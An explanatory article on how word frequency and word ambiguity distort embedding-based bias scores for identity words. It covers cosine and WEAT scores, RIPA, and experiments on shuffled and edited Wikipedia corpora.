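# Word frequency and number of word senses as confounds in embedding bias scores for identity words

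## What does an embedding bias score measure for an identity word?

A word embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a computer program learns for each word from the words that occur near it in a large body of text, the corpus. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Since about 2016, researchers have used this property to study stereotypes. If the vector for "nurse" is closer to the vector for "she" than to the vector for "he", they treat the difference as a sign of how people write about nurses. A bias score measures that difference, and social scientists and computer scientists now compute such scores for occupations, ethnic groups, first names and insults.

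This use of the score assumes that a word's position reflects how texts describe the people it names. But the word's frequency in the corpus and its number of senses can also affect its position. "Minor", for example, can mean a child in law, a type of musical key, or unimportant. If either property moves a word's vector, part of its bias score has nothing to do with the group.

### How a program learns a vector

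Word embeddings build on an observation linguists made in the 1950s, that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate it in *Speech and Language Processing* with the word "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word but sees it near "garlic", "rice" and "delicious" can guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear near the same words.

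Most studies of bias scores use a training method that turns this guess into arithmetic: skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), part of the word2vec software. The program starts by giving every word a random vector. It then works through the corpus with a window of a few words on either side of each target. In "tablespoon of apricot jam", the word "jam" is a real neighbour of "apricot", so the program adjusts both vectors to raise their dot product (multiply matching entries, then add up the results). For each real neighbour it also draws a few noise words at random, say "Tolstoy" and "matrix", and lowers their dot products with "apricot". The model's estimate that a word c is a real neighbour of a target w is

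P(neighbour) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c·w)),

and training pushes this probability up for real neighbours and down for noise words. After many passes, words with interchangeable neighbours have vectors that point in nearly the same direction.

GloVe, another common method, starts from a table of how often each pair of words occurs together in the whole corpus. FastText extends word2vec by adding up vectors for fragments of a word's spelling. All three produce static embeddings, which give each word form the same vector in every sentence. *Contextualized Embeddings and Transformer Networks* (Surdeanu and Valenzuela-Escárcega, 2024) gives the example of "bank", which has a single vector for both the lender and the riverside.

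Contextual embedding models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, explain that BERT is trained to guess a hidden word from the words on both sides. Its vector for "bank" can therefore differ between a sentence about loans and one about a river. To score a word with such a model, however, researchers often average its vectors over a sample of sentences. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) uses up to 20 sentences per word. The average is again one vector for all the word's senses in the sample.

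### Cosine similarity and the basic score

The usual measure of how related two words are is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where |u| is the length of u. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Jurafsky and Martin work an example from raw counts of three neighbouring words, "pie", "data" and "computer". "Information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry". They also explain the division by length. Frequent words have longer count vectors, so a plain dot product would make them look similar to everything. Cosine removes that effect of length. It does nothing about any effect that frequency has on a vector's direction.

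The same cosine means different things in different models. For example, a cosine of 0.9 would be far above average in word2vec but below average in GPT-2. Ono and colleagues sampled 2,000 vectors from each of seven models and averaged the cosines within each model. The average was 0.059 for word2vec, 0.192 for GloVe, 0.821 for BERT and 0.997 for GPT-2.

Bias scores are therefore differences. The researcher chooses two sets of seed words, A and B, to represent the two sides of a comparison, and computes for a target word w

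s(w, A, B) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B).

With a single pair of seed words, this reduces to cos(w, he) − cos(w, she). *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (Du, Fang and Nguyen, 2021) lists this form as one of the most common in earlier work.

In a toy example with two-number vectors, "nurse" is (3, 4) and the seed words have the vectors in the table. The last column repeats the calculation with "nurse" moved to (1, 1).

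| Seed word | Vector | Cosine with "nurse" at (3, 4) | Cosine with "nurse" at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| him | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| she | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| her | (5, 12) | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| **Score** | | **−0.10** | **+0.03** |

The cosine with "him" is 24/25 = 0.96, because the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and both vectors have length 5. The male seed words average 0.78 and the female ones 0.88, so the score is −0.10, a lean towards the female side. In the last column the lean has changed sides, although the seed words' vectors are the same. Texts that portrayed nurses differently could cause this change, but in principle so could many sentences that use "nurse" as a verb, as in nursing a drink or a grudge.

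### WEAT and its effect size

The best-known test built on this score is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. The journal version, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, appeared in *Science* in 2017. Their model was the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories and take faster sorting as a sign of mental association. WEAT replaces reaction times with cosines. It takes two sets of target words, X and Y, and asks whether they differ in their scores against the same seed words. The effect size is

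d = (mean score of X − mean score of Y) / (standard deviation of the scores of all the words in X and Y).

The p-value comes from a permutation test, which splits the pooled target words into two equal sets in every possible way, or in a large random sample of ways. The p-value is the fraction of these splits in which the difference exceeds the observed one.

In a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text, European American first names were more strongly associated with pleasant words, relative to unpleasant ones, than African American names were (d = 1.41). The original experiment with human subjects found d = 1.17. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues stress that the two numbers are not on the same scale. The human figure describes variation among people, whereas the "subjects" of a WEAT are words, and the embedding has no information about how individual writers differ.

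The effect size also doesn't show how large the underlying scores are. If the two words in X score 0.3 and 0.1, and the two in Y score −0.1 and −0.3, the means differ by 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.224, and d is 1.79. Dividing all four scores by a hundred leaves d unchanged. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that with one target word on each side, d must be either 2, the maximum, or −2, however small the difference. In their embedding, "door" scored as more male than "curtain" when the seed words were "masculine" and "feminine", with a raw difference of 0.021 and an effect size of 2.0. With "woman" and "man" as seeds, "door" scored as more female, again with the maximum effect size. A claim that frequency changes "the bias" therefore needs to specify whether it concerns a word's score or a standardized contrast between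 two lists.

### Identity words and the reasons for scoring them

An identity word labels a person or a group. Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, chose 57, including "dentist", "judge", "toddler", "thug", "Asian", "minor" and "principal". First names are also identity words when they stand in for groups, as they do in WEAT, whose name lists come from the psychological experiments it was designed to replicate.

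Beliefs about such labels matter because people treat others according to the label they apply. Joseph and Morgan open with the 2015 protests in Baltimore, when a city councilman objected on television to the word "thugs" for the protesters and called them children. Their survey respondents estimated that 42.4% of thugs are black, a higher share than for any other identity in the study except "criminal". But surveys are slow, and English has tens of thousands of identity words, each open to judgement on many dimensions. Surveys also can't measure the beliefs of people who lived in 1900. Researchers have instead used embeddings trained on old books or newspapers to trace ethnic and gender stereotypes over one and two centuries. Ono and colleagues' review cites others who have scored clinical notes and legal opinions.

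Engineers used bias scores for a different reason, to audit language software. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) describes how WEAT, designed to show that word embeddings can replicate the Implicit Association Test, later became a predictor of bias in embedding spaces by "a somewhat muddy logical journey". Work on removing bias from embeddings also assumed that the applications built on them would become less biased as a result. To test that assumption, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues raised and lowered the bias of embeddings, used them in systems that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how unequally those systems performed across groups. They found no reliable correlation between the WEAT effect size and this inequality. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision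 Leakage* (2026) reviews later work on language models and reports the same gap between measured associations and behaviour. A bias score is thus at best evidence about text and the vectors learned from it, and the effects of word frequency and ambiguity bear on whether that evidence is good.

### Frequency, senses and the roles a variable can play

Nearly every occurrence of "dentist" refers to a person who treats teeth, so nearly every neighbour that shapes its vector has something to do with dentists. "Principal" can mean the head of a school, a sum of money lent at interest, or "main", and a static embedding blends the neighbours of all three senses. Joseph and Morgan's respondents had to judge what sort of people hold the identity, which steers them to the school sense. The survey and the embedding may then disagree about "principal" even if the texts portray head teachers exactly as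 the respondents do. Researchers usually measure ambiguity by counting a word's entries in WordNet, an electronic dictionary that lists meanings separately. Their models normally use the logarithm of frequency, so an increase from 100 occurrences to 1,000 counts the same as one from 1,000 to 10,000.

Word frequency and number of senses caused problems from the start. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues dropped some African American names that were too rare in the corpus, then deleted an equal number of European American names at random to keep the lists balanced. For a separate test on names that both sexes use, they discarded the 20% of names whose vectors looked least like those of names, because some names, such as "Will", are also ordinary words.

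Frequency and ambiguity, often called "confounds", can affect an analysis in more than one way. A *confounder* is a variable that influences two others and so creates or distorts the association between them. The number of senses, for example, can confound the relation between frequency and bias score. A word with many senses can be used on more occasions, which may make it more frequent. If its extra senses also shift its bias score, frequent words will tend to have unusual scores even if frequency itself has no effect on them.

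A *moderator* changes how strong or how accurate a relation is. Suppose scores track survey answers closely for words like "dentist" and loosely for ambiguous words like "principal". Ambiguity then moderates the relation between scores and survey answers, which it can do without pushing scores in one direction.

A *mediator* is a link in a causal chain. Writers have fewer occasions to mention members of a small ethnic group, so first names typical of that group occur less often, and their rarity may shift their vectors. Frequency is then a mediator between group size and the bias score. Holding it constant would remove part of the effect under study, whereas holding a confounder constant removes a distortion.

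Researchers usually use regression to hold a variable constant. In a regression that controls for sense count, the coefficient on log frequency estimates the average difference in the outcome between words that have the same number of senses but differ by one unit in log frequency. A standardized coefficient expresses the same relation as the number of standard deviations the outcome changes when the predictor rises by one standard deviation, so researchers can compare predictors measured on different scales.

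### Three different outcomes

What such a coefficient means depends on the outcome in the regression, and studies of frequency and ambiguity have used three.

**The level of the score** is the number itself, such as −0.10 for "nurse" in the toy case. Word frequency or number of senses confounds the level if a word would score differently when it was rarer or had fewer meanings, while texts still described the group in the same way.

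Joseph and Morgan correlated scores with average survey answers across identities. For each belief, they also computed how often the embedding agreed with respondents on whether an identity ranked above or below another. On average it did so for 74.9% of the beliefs in their new survey, using the best method for each dimension. They used log frequency and the WordNet count, among other variables, to predict this ranking accuracy. A positive coefficient on frequency would mean that scores for common words match opinion better, but it would not show whether those scores are higher or lower.

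SGNS starts from random vectors and draws random noise words, so two training runs on the same corpus give somewhat different bias scores. Du and colleagues trained 32 embeddings for each combination of corpus and algorithm, changing only the random seed, and found that most words kept similar scores. Agreement between three scoring formulas was generally low. They then used regression to examine which properties of a word are associated with more consistent scores.

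A factor can affect one outcome without affecting the others. If a quirk of the corpus added 0.05 to every score, the levels would change but the correlation with surveys would not. If rarity pushed a name's vector in the same direction in every training run, the name's score would be consistent across training runs but still wrong as a measure of how people write about the group.

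## Why does a word's frequency affect its vector?

A word's frequency affects both the length and the direction of its vector, and either effect can change a bias score. Two words that appear in the same contexts can therefore have different vectors if, for example, one is a hundred times as common as the other.

### What SGNS and GloVe compute

SGNS learns two vectors for every word: a word vector, which researchers keep, and a context vector, which represents the word when it occurs as a neighbour of another word and which they usually discard. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what the dot product of a word vector w and a context vector c would be if training succeeded completely. For each pair, the training objective weighs the number of times the two words occur together against the number of noise pairs the program can expect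 to draw. Setting its derivative to zero gives

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k,

where k is the number of noise words per real neighbour and PMI is the pointwise mutual information,

PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))].

PMI compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose a corpus yields a million word–neighbour pairs, with "nurse" as the word in 1,000 of them and "hospital" as the neighbour in 2,000. By chance, they would occur together twice. If they occur together 20 times, the PMI is log 10 = 2.30, and with k = 5 the dot product should be 2.30 − log 5 = 0.69. SGNS searches for word vectors and context vectors whose dot products reproduce the table of these values for all pairs of words, without constructing the table itself. Levy and Goldberg therefore describe it as implicitly factorizing a shifted PMI matrix.

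*On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) notes that GloVe instead factorizes a table of log co-occurrence counts. If "nurse" became twice as common in the same contexts, it would occur with "hospital" 40 times, chance would predict four, and the PMI would still be log 10. But every log count in the row for "nurse" would rise by log 2. GloVe also learns a separate number for each word, called a bias term (unrelated to stereotypes), which can absorb this rise. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite a conjecture that, in practice, each word's bias term ends up equal to the log of that word's count. If so, GloVe's vectors would also encode PMI.

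Frequency should therefore cancel out of an ideal SGNS embedding. But real vectors have too few entries to reproduce the whole table. On English Wikipedia, with k = 5, Levy and Goldberg found that SGNS missed the best possible value of its objective by 36% with 500-entry vectors and by 7% with 1,000-entry vectors. The objective also penalizes errors on frequent pairs more heavily, so the dot products for a rare word can be further from their targets.

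The table also helps explain vector length. A word with high PMI with its neighbours needs large dot products, which a longer vector can supply. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, showed that the squared length of an SGNS vector is almost proportional to the word's average PMI with its neighbours. This average, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the word's neighbours differ from the general mix of words in the corpus. In a corpus of 17 million words, a linear fit between the two accounted for 83% of the variance among words that occurred more than 1,000 times. "The", "in" and "and" had the lowest averages, about 0.04, because they occur next to almost anything. "Landesverband", a German word for a regional association, had an average of 10.05.

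### Equal inner products, unequal cosines

With raw count vectors, the division by length in the cosine removes an effect of frequency. But PMI has already divided frequency out, and dividing by length can bring it back. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 1, for a target word w and one seed word on each side, x and y:

1. Call w unbiased if the table has the same value for w with x as for w with y. "Door" is unbiased in this sense if its PMI with "he" equals its PMI with "she".
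2. Assume that the vectors reproduce the table perfectly and that every context vector is the same multiple of the corresponding word vector. An unbiased word then has equal inner products (dot products) with the two seeds: w · x = w · y.
3. The bias score is cos(w, x) − cos(w, y) = (1/|w|) × (w · x/|x| − w · y/|y|).
4. Assume that squared length is a linear function of log probability, so that |x|² = α₁ log p(x) + α₂, and likewise for y. The numerators in step 3 are equal, so the score is zero only if |x| = |y|, which requires p(x) = p(y).

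Suppose the target's inner products with the two seeds are both 6, the target's length is 3, and the seeds have lengths 4 and 5. The cosines are 6/(3 × 4) = 0.5 and 6/(3 × 5) = 0.4. The score, which is their difference, is 0.1, although the target is equally associated with both seeds in the table.

Changing a vector's length doesn't affect its cosine with another vector if its direction stays the same. Here the inner products stay the same instead, so the longer seed vector has to lie at a wider angle to the target, 66 degrees instead of 60. The sign of the error depends on the inner products. If both were −6, the score would be −0.1. If both were zero, both cosines would be zero whatever the lengths, and the "if and only if" in the proposition doesn't account for this exception.

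Ethayarajh and colleagues expect frequency to cause little trouble for pairs such as "man" and "woman", which are about equally common in most corpora, and more for looser lists such as pleasant and unpleasant words. But standard gender seed words can also differ in frequency. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) report that "he" occurs about 3.3 times as often as "she" in the 2021 English Wikipedia.

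### RIPA, a score without word-by-word normalization

As a replacement for the cosine score, Ethayarajh and colleagues propose the relational inner product association (RIPA):

RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / |x − y|.

RIPA normalizes only the difference between the two seed vectors, scaling it to length 1. It doesn't divide by the length of the target vector or of either seed vector. In the worked case, it gives (6 − 6)/|x − y| = 0, whatever the lengths of the seed vectors. With several seed pairs, RIPA replaces this scaled difference with the first principal component of the pairs' differences, which is the direction that captures the most variation among them.

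RIPA uses the target word's vector w at its full length, so the score can lie anywhere between −|w| and |w|. If frequency affects that length, it also affects the score.

Under the assumptions of the proof, RIPA for an SGNS embedding is a multiple of log [p(w|x)/p(w|y)], which compares how likely w is to occur near each seed. This let Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate from the corpus what each score should be. For 200 gender-neutral words, the average size of the score was 0.125 in the corpus and 0.119 in the embedding. For "nurse", the score was −0.190 in the corpus and −1.047 in the embedding. The proof assumes perfect reconstruction, which would make the two figures equal. Even allowing for the constants they had to estimate, that assumption looks poor for "nurse", the kind of word that bias studies score.

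The assumption about context vectors is doubtful too. In *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, Mimno and Thompson (2017) found that SGNS context vectors point away from the word vectors, with negative dot products for almost all pairs. Proposition 1 therefore proves only that cosine can create a bias score where the corpus has no bias, not how large the error is in a real embedding.

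### Does length rise or fall with frequency?

The proof also relies on a link between length and frequency, for which Ethayarajh and colleagues cite Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*. Arora and colleagues model a text as a topic that drifts slowly from word to word. The better a word's vector matches the current topic, the more probable the word. From this they derive

log p(w) ≈ |w|²/(2d) − log Z,

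where d is the number of entries in a vector and Z is a constant. Common words should therefore have longer vectors. In a test on 68,430 words, each occurring at least 1,000 times in Wikipedia, the correlation between squared length and log frequency was 0.75. They measured it on vectors from their own training method, though, and not on word2vec or GloVe vectors. Du and colleagues cite the same work as finding a negative correlation, which is the reverse of what it reports.

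Real words differ in both frequency and context, so a correlation can't separate the effects of the two. Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, separated them by editing the corpus. They took a word such as "protestant", which occurs 13,404 times in their copy of Wikipedia, and replaced about half of its occurrences, chosen at random, with the invented word PROTESTANT_1, about a quarter with PROTESTANT_2, and so on. The invented words shared the same contexts but differed in frequency, and the more frequent ones had longer vectors. In a second experiment, they kept frequency constant and scattered some of a word's occurrences at random through the corpus. The more occurrences they scattered, the shorter the word's vector became.

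The experiment used CBOW, the variant of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours, without the usual step of discarding many occurrences of very common words. Both choices limit how far the result applies to a standard SGNS embedding. Still, the invented words in each family had nearly the same PMI with every neighbour, so an ideal factorization would have given them nearly the same vector, and the difference between their vectors must come from training.

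Earlier that year, Schakel and Wilson had used skip-gram on about 29,000 physics abstracts. *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words* (2015) found that average vector length rose with frequency up to about 30 occurrences and then fell. The names of the months show both tendencies. "October" occurred 11 times and had a length of 3.83, while "June" occurred 73 times and had a length of 5.95. Both appear mainly in the dates of conferences and schools. "May" occurred 2,229 times, mostly as a verb in varied contexts, and had a length of 2.23. "The" occurred 257,866 times and had a length of 1.49. Schakel and Wilson explain that different contexts pull a vector in different directions during training, and the pulls partly cancel.

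These results are compatible. When a word's contexts stay the same, its vector gets longer as its frequency rises. Across a real vocabulary, the most common words also occur in the most varied contexts, which shortens their vectors, so in skip-gram vector length rises with frequency and then falls. The straight line in step 4 of the proof is therefore a poor general description of SGNS. The danger identified in Proposition 1 remains, because it requires only that the seed vectors differ in length. But matching seeds on frequency doesn't guarantee vectors of equal length, since one seed may occur in more varied contexts than the other.

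### Frequent and rare words point in different directions

The vectors of Wilson and Schakel's invented words also differed in direction. In the family built from "the", a word's cosine with the most common member fell steadily as its frequency dropped. The other families built from real words showed the same trend over shorter frequency ranges. This is the more serious finding for bias scores, because a cosine depends only on direction.

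Gong, He and colleagues (2018), in *FRAGE*, looked for the same effect across whole vocabularies, using word2vec vectors from Google News and the word vectors of a translation model. In one of their examples, the nearest neighbours of "Peking" included "quickest" and "epigenetic", while "Beijing" was far away. More than 90% of the nearest neighbours of rare words were also rare, but about 80% would be rare by chance, because they counted 80% of the vocabulary as rare. In the Google News data, a word was rare if it made up less than one in ten million words. Common role nouns such as "judge" should easily exceed that frequency, but unusual first names may not.

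Gong and colleagues attribute the separation to the number of training updates each word receives. Vectors start near the origin, and training adjusts a word's vector each time the word appears. On average, the vectors of popular words moved twice as far as those of rare words. This would explain why rare words stay close to their random starting points and why their neighbours can make so little sense.

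Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found a more general pattern in five English embeddings, including word2vec and GloVe. The vectors in each embedding share a large common part, their mean. In GloVe, the mean had a length of 3.15, compared with an average vector length of 8.30. After subtracting the mean, Mu and Viswanath computed the directions along which the vectors vary most. A word's position along the top two depended visibly on its frequency. They recommend removing the mean and these dominant directions, which is one of several proposed corrections.

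Some methods separate words by frequency more clearly than others. Mimno and Thompson sampled 100 words from each of four frequency bands and compared them with the sample's average vector. In GloVe, frequent words clustered together and pointed away from rare ones. In SGNS, all the words lay in a narrow cone around the average, and frequency band made relatively little difference. Mimno and Thompson attribute the cone to the noise words. Early in training, each noise word pushes a word's vector away about as strongly as a real neighbour pulls it closer. There are several noise words for every real neighbour, so the word vectors and context vectors move into opposite regions.

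Even if frequency is only weakly related to the average vector, it can still affect direction within the cone. When Valentini and colleagues scaled SGNS vectors to length 1 to remove any effect of length, words' positions along the two directions of greatest variation still varied with frequency. In SGNS, GloVe and FastText, pairs of frequent words had higher average cosine similarity than other pairs. Similarity also depended on frequency after the words in the corpus were shuffled, which destroys every context.

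Such a direction can produce a bias score even for a word with no gender component. In an invented example, the first number in each vector represents gender and the second represents frequency, with "he" at (1, 2) and the less common "she" at (−1, 1). A common target word at (0, 2) has cosines of 0.89 with "he" and 0.71 with "she", so it scores +0.19, a male lean. A rare target word at (0, −2) scores −0.19, a female lean. RIPA has the same problem. It scores the two target words +0.89 and −0.89 because the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" contains a frequency component as well as a gender component.

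## Do bias scores change when only frequency changes?

Two studies from Buenos Aires, by overlapping teams, tested whether frequency alone can affect a bias score. One destroyed the contexts of every word in a corpus but kept the frequencies. The other changed the frequency of a single seed word and tried to keep its contexts the same.

### Gender scores for 222,144 words

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings*, began with two ready-made embeddings. They computed the usual bias score, which is a word's mean cosine similarity to eight female seed words (female, woman, girl, sister, she, her, hers, daughter) minus its mean cosine similarity to eight male ones (male, man, boy, brother, he, him, his, son). In both Buenos Aires studies, a positive score therefore means that a word leans female.

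They then sorted the vocabulary into frequency bins and computed an effect size for each bin by dividing its mean score by the standard deviation of its scores. An effect size of −1 means the bin's mean score is one standard deviation to the male side of zero. In the GloVe embedding, roughly the 3,200 most frequent words leaned male, with large effect sizes, and rarer words leaned female. In word2vec vectors from Google News, the 100 most frequent words leaned male with a large effect size, and less frequent words leaned female with a small one.

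To work with exact counts, the team trained its own SGNS and GloVe embeddings on the English Wikipedia of April 2021, about 1.7 billion words. They scored the 222,144 words that occur at least 100 times. Over half of these occur fewer than about 316 times, and only 117 occur more than a million times. As before, the more frequent a word was, the more male its GloVe score. Frequent words also leaned male in SGNS, with medium to large effect sizes.

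For comparison, they computed a score straight from co-occurrence counts, without any vectors. If A is the set of female seeds and B the set of male ones, the score of a target word x is

PMI(x, A) − PMI(x, B) = log [P(x | A) / P(x | B)],

where P(x | A) is the proportion of the words near female seeds that are x. The target's own frequency appears in both PMI terms and cancels. Suppose the female seeds have a million neighbours in a corpus, 50 of them "nurse", and the male seeds have three million, 60 of them "nurse". The proportions are 0.00005 and 0.00002, so the score is log 2.5 = 0.92, a female lean, even though "nurse" occurs near male words more often.

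On Wikipedia, this score leaned slightly male on average in every frequency bin. Scores varied most for rare words because PMI is noisy when counts are small.

The contrast doesn't yet prove that the embeddings are wrong. The PMI score depends only on which words occur near a seed word, whereas an embedding also reflects shared neighbours. Frequent words might resemble male words because they share neighbours, and the PMI score would miss this.

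### The shuffled corpora

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues shuffled all the words of Wikipedia five times, computed the bias scores on each shuffled corpus and averaged each word's five scores. Shuffling leaves every word's count unchanged but makes its neighbours random. "Nurse" then occurs near "hospital" only as often as chance predicts, so a score that measured only how texts portray nurses should be near zero.

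In both SGNS and GloVe, frequent words still leaned male on average. The lean grew with frequency, and effect sizes were large for words with around 10,000 or more occurrences, which make up about 5% of the vocabulary (about 11,800 words). Rare words leaned female in GloVe and slightly male in SGNS. The PMI score had a similar slight male skew at every frequency, with no clear trend. This skew is puzzling because the formula also divides out the frequencies of the seed words, and the paper doesn't derive it.

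The team's explanation for the embedding result is that the two sets of seed words differ in frequency:

| Male seed | Count | Female seed | Count | Male count ÷ female count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 11,815,189 | she | 3,517,570 | 3.4 |
| his | 9,603,118 | her | 3,720,408 | 2.6 |
| him | 1,811,552 | hers | 5,706 | 317 |
| son | 541,828 | daughter | 294,043 | 1.8 |
| man | 443,881 | woman | 236,954 | 1.9 |
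| brother | 287,544 | sister | 179,511 | 1.6 |
| male | 181,471 | female | 282,159 | 0.6 |
| boy | 124,326 | girl | 141,616 | 0.9 |

Frequent words have high cosines with one another even in shuffled text, so a frequent target word will tend to lie closer to "he" (11.8 million occurrences) than to "she" (3.5 million). The largest gap in the table arises because "her" corresponds to both "his" and "him", so the rare "hers" fills the eighth place in the female list. The score weights every seed equally, so "hers" affects the female average as much as "she" does.

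Valentini, Rosati and colleagues regard the imbalance between "he" and "she" as a bias in its own right, which researchers can measure by counting. A stereotype score is supposed to measure the contexts in which men and women appear. The shuffling experiment didn't vary the frequencies of the seed words, so it couldn't confirm that the imbalance was the cause.

### Making "he" rarer

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues varied word frequency in their second experiment. They used only one seed word on each side of the score, "she" and "he", and deleted randomly chosen sentences containing "he" from Wikipedia. This produced three corpora in which "he" occurred 10^6, 10^5 and 10^4 times, down from about 10^7.07. "She" lost only the occurrences that shared a sentence with a deleted "he", and fell from 10^6.55 to no lower than 10^6.52. Because the deletions were random, the remaining sentences should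 portray "he" much as before.

They trained embeddings on each corpus and rescored words from the Glasgow Norms, a set of about 5,500 English words that volunteers rated from feminine to masculine. They left out homonyms, which keeps the most obvious cases of multiple meaning out of the result, and any word whose own frequency moved to a different bin. This left 4,384 target words. The three training methods responded differently:

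| Method | Frequent target words, as "he" became rarer | Less frequent target words |
|---|---|---|
| SGNS | Scores became more female | Scores stayed roughly constant |
| FastText | Scores became more female | Scores became more female |
| GloVe | Scores became more female | Below about 10,000 occurrences, scores became more male |

In FastText, once "he" was rare enough, the average bias score in every frequency group was female. A researcher who looked up only one occupation in that embedding might report a strong female stereotype without noticing that the rest of the vocabulary also scored as female on average. Comparing the occupation with other words would reveal the problem, because a shift common to all words doesn't change their order.

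With GloVe, changing word frequency also changes the order of words by bias score, so comparing their order instead of their scores wouldn't help. Frequent target words moved towards the more frequent seed word, and rare ones towards the rarer seed. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle", which human raters considered masculine, scored as female. So did "new" and "art", which the raters considered neutral, and these words could score as more female than "hostess". "Lioness" scored as male, at times more so than "wrestler" or "war". Valentini, Sosa and colleagues chose GloVe for these examples because it seemed to have the strongest distortion, so the examples show how bad the problem can get rather than what is typical.

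When the team deleted sentences with "she" instead, the pattern from the first experiment reversed, as expected, in GloVe and for frequent words in SGNS. It did not reverse in FastText, and the paper offers no hypothesis about why. Any general account of how seed frequency affects FastText scores is therefore incomplete.

The deletions may also have changed more than the frequency of "he". They removed up to 15% of the corpus's 78 million sentences, including many of the contexts in which words like "wrestler" occurred near "he", "his" and "him". Part of the move towards "she" could reflect a real change in the remaining text.

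Two further experiments make this unlikely to be the main cause. One used "african" and "european" as seeds, and the other used "rich" and "poor". Both varied the frequency of the second word from 10^4 to 10^6 occurrences, deleting sentences to lower it and duplicating them to raise it. "European" starts at about 380,000 occurrences, so even the largest deletion removed less than 0.5% of the corpus. Yet the scores in each frequency group changed in much the same way as the gender scores had. The first experiment's result therefore extends beyond pronouns, and research on ethnic or class stereotypes faces the same difficulty.

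### Training settings and training time

Such a result could depend on the choice of settings. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues trained 78 embeddings on shuffled text, 36 each with SGNS and FastText and six with GloVe. They varied the window size, the number of noise words and how strongly the sampling of noise words favoured frequent words. They also tried adding each word's context vector to its word vector. For each embedding, they computed the average cosine between words from every combination of frequency bins and measured how far these averages departed from a single common value. If frequency had no effect, the departures would be close to zero.

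They were well above zero in all 78 cases, and in a regression no setting reliably made them larger or smaller. But the test covers cosines between pairs of words, not bias scores, which are differences between cosines. A setting could bring a target's cosines with "he" and "she" closer together without changing the overall dependence on frequency. The team didn't vary the length of the vectors or the amount of training.

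The paper follows one SGNS embedding of shuffled text through successive epochs (complete passes through the corpus). After the first epoch, the vectors of rare words were relatively similar to one another. The paper's explanation is that they had received few updates and were still close to their starting points. This explanation is incomplete, because random starting vectors should point in unrelated directions. Frequent words had received many updates from a broad mix of random neighbours. With further training, frequency accounted for more of the variation between vectors, and by the last epoch it was the largest source. Frequent words had become similar to one another, while rare words had spread out, probably because each had learned from its own small and noisy sample of neighbours.

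A shuffled corpus contains no meaningful contexts for the program to learn, so little besides frequency can influence the embeddings. The experiment doesn't test whether longer training on ordinary text also makes the distortion worse.

### A masculine default?

In *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, published a few months before the shuffling study, Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) reported the same association between frequency and male scores. They used a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text and a FastText embedding trained on 600 billion. Of the 1,000 most frequent words in GloVe, 774 were more associated with men than with women. They took this as direct evidence of a "masculine default" in everyday English, meaning that writers treat men as the standard and women as the exception.

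The proportion of words that leaned male fell as the list grew longer:

| Most frequent words | Male in GloVe | Male in FastText |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 55% | 57% |

Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues used the same 16 seed words as the shuffling study. Their formula divides the difference in mean cosines by the standard deviation of the word's 16 cosines, which changes the size of a score but never its sign. The table counts signs, so its counts would be the same with the undivided score, which Valentini, Rosati and colleagues found to lean male among frequent words in shuffled text. Neither paper cites the other. *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* mentions earlier evidence that frequency affects vectors, but it doesn't test a shuffled corpus or check how common the seed words are.

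The 77% figure therefore has no clear interpretation. It is also unclear what a masculine default would mean for the words at the very top of the list, most of which are grammatical words such as "the" and "of". The smaller percentages in FastText are ambiguous too. They may reflect an improvement in the representation of women between the GloVe text of 2014 and the FastText text of 2017, as Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues suggest, but the training method also changed, and unequal seeds affected GloVe and FastText differently in the experiments with "he".

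Other results in the same paper are harder to attribute to frequency. When the team grouped the most frequent words with clear female or male scores, the female groups included "cinnamon", "recipes" and "teaspoon", and the male groups included "circuit", "physics" and "software". Frequency alone does not explain why kitchen words scored female and technical words scored male. The frequency artefact therefore casts much more doubt on the claim that common words in general lean male than on the contrasts between topics.

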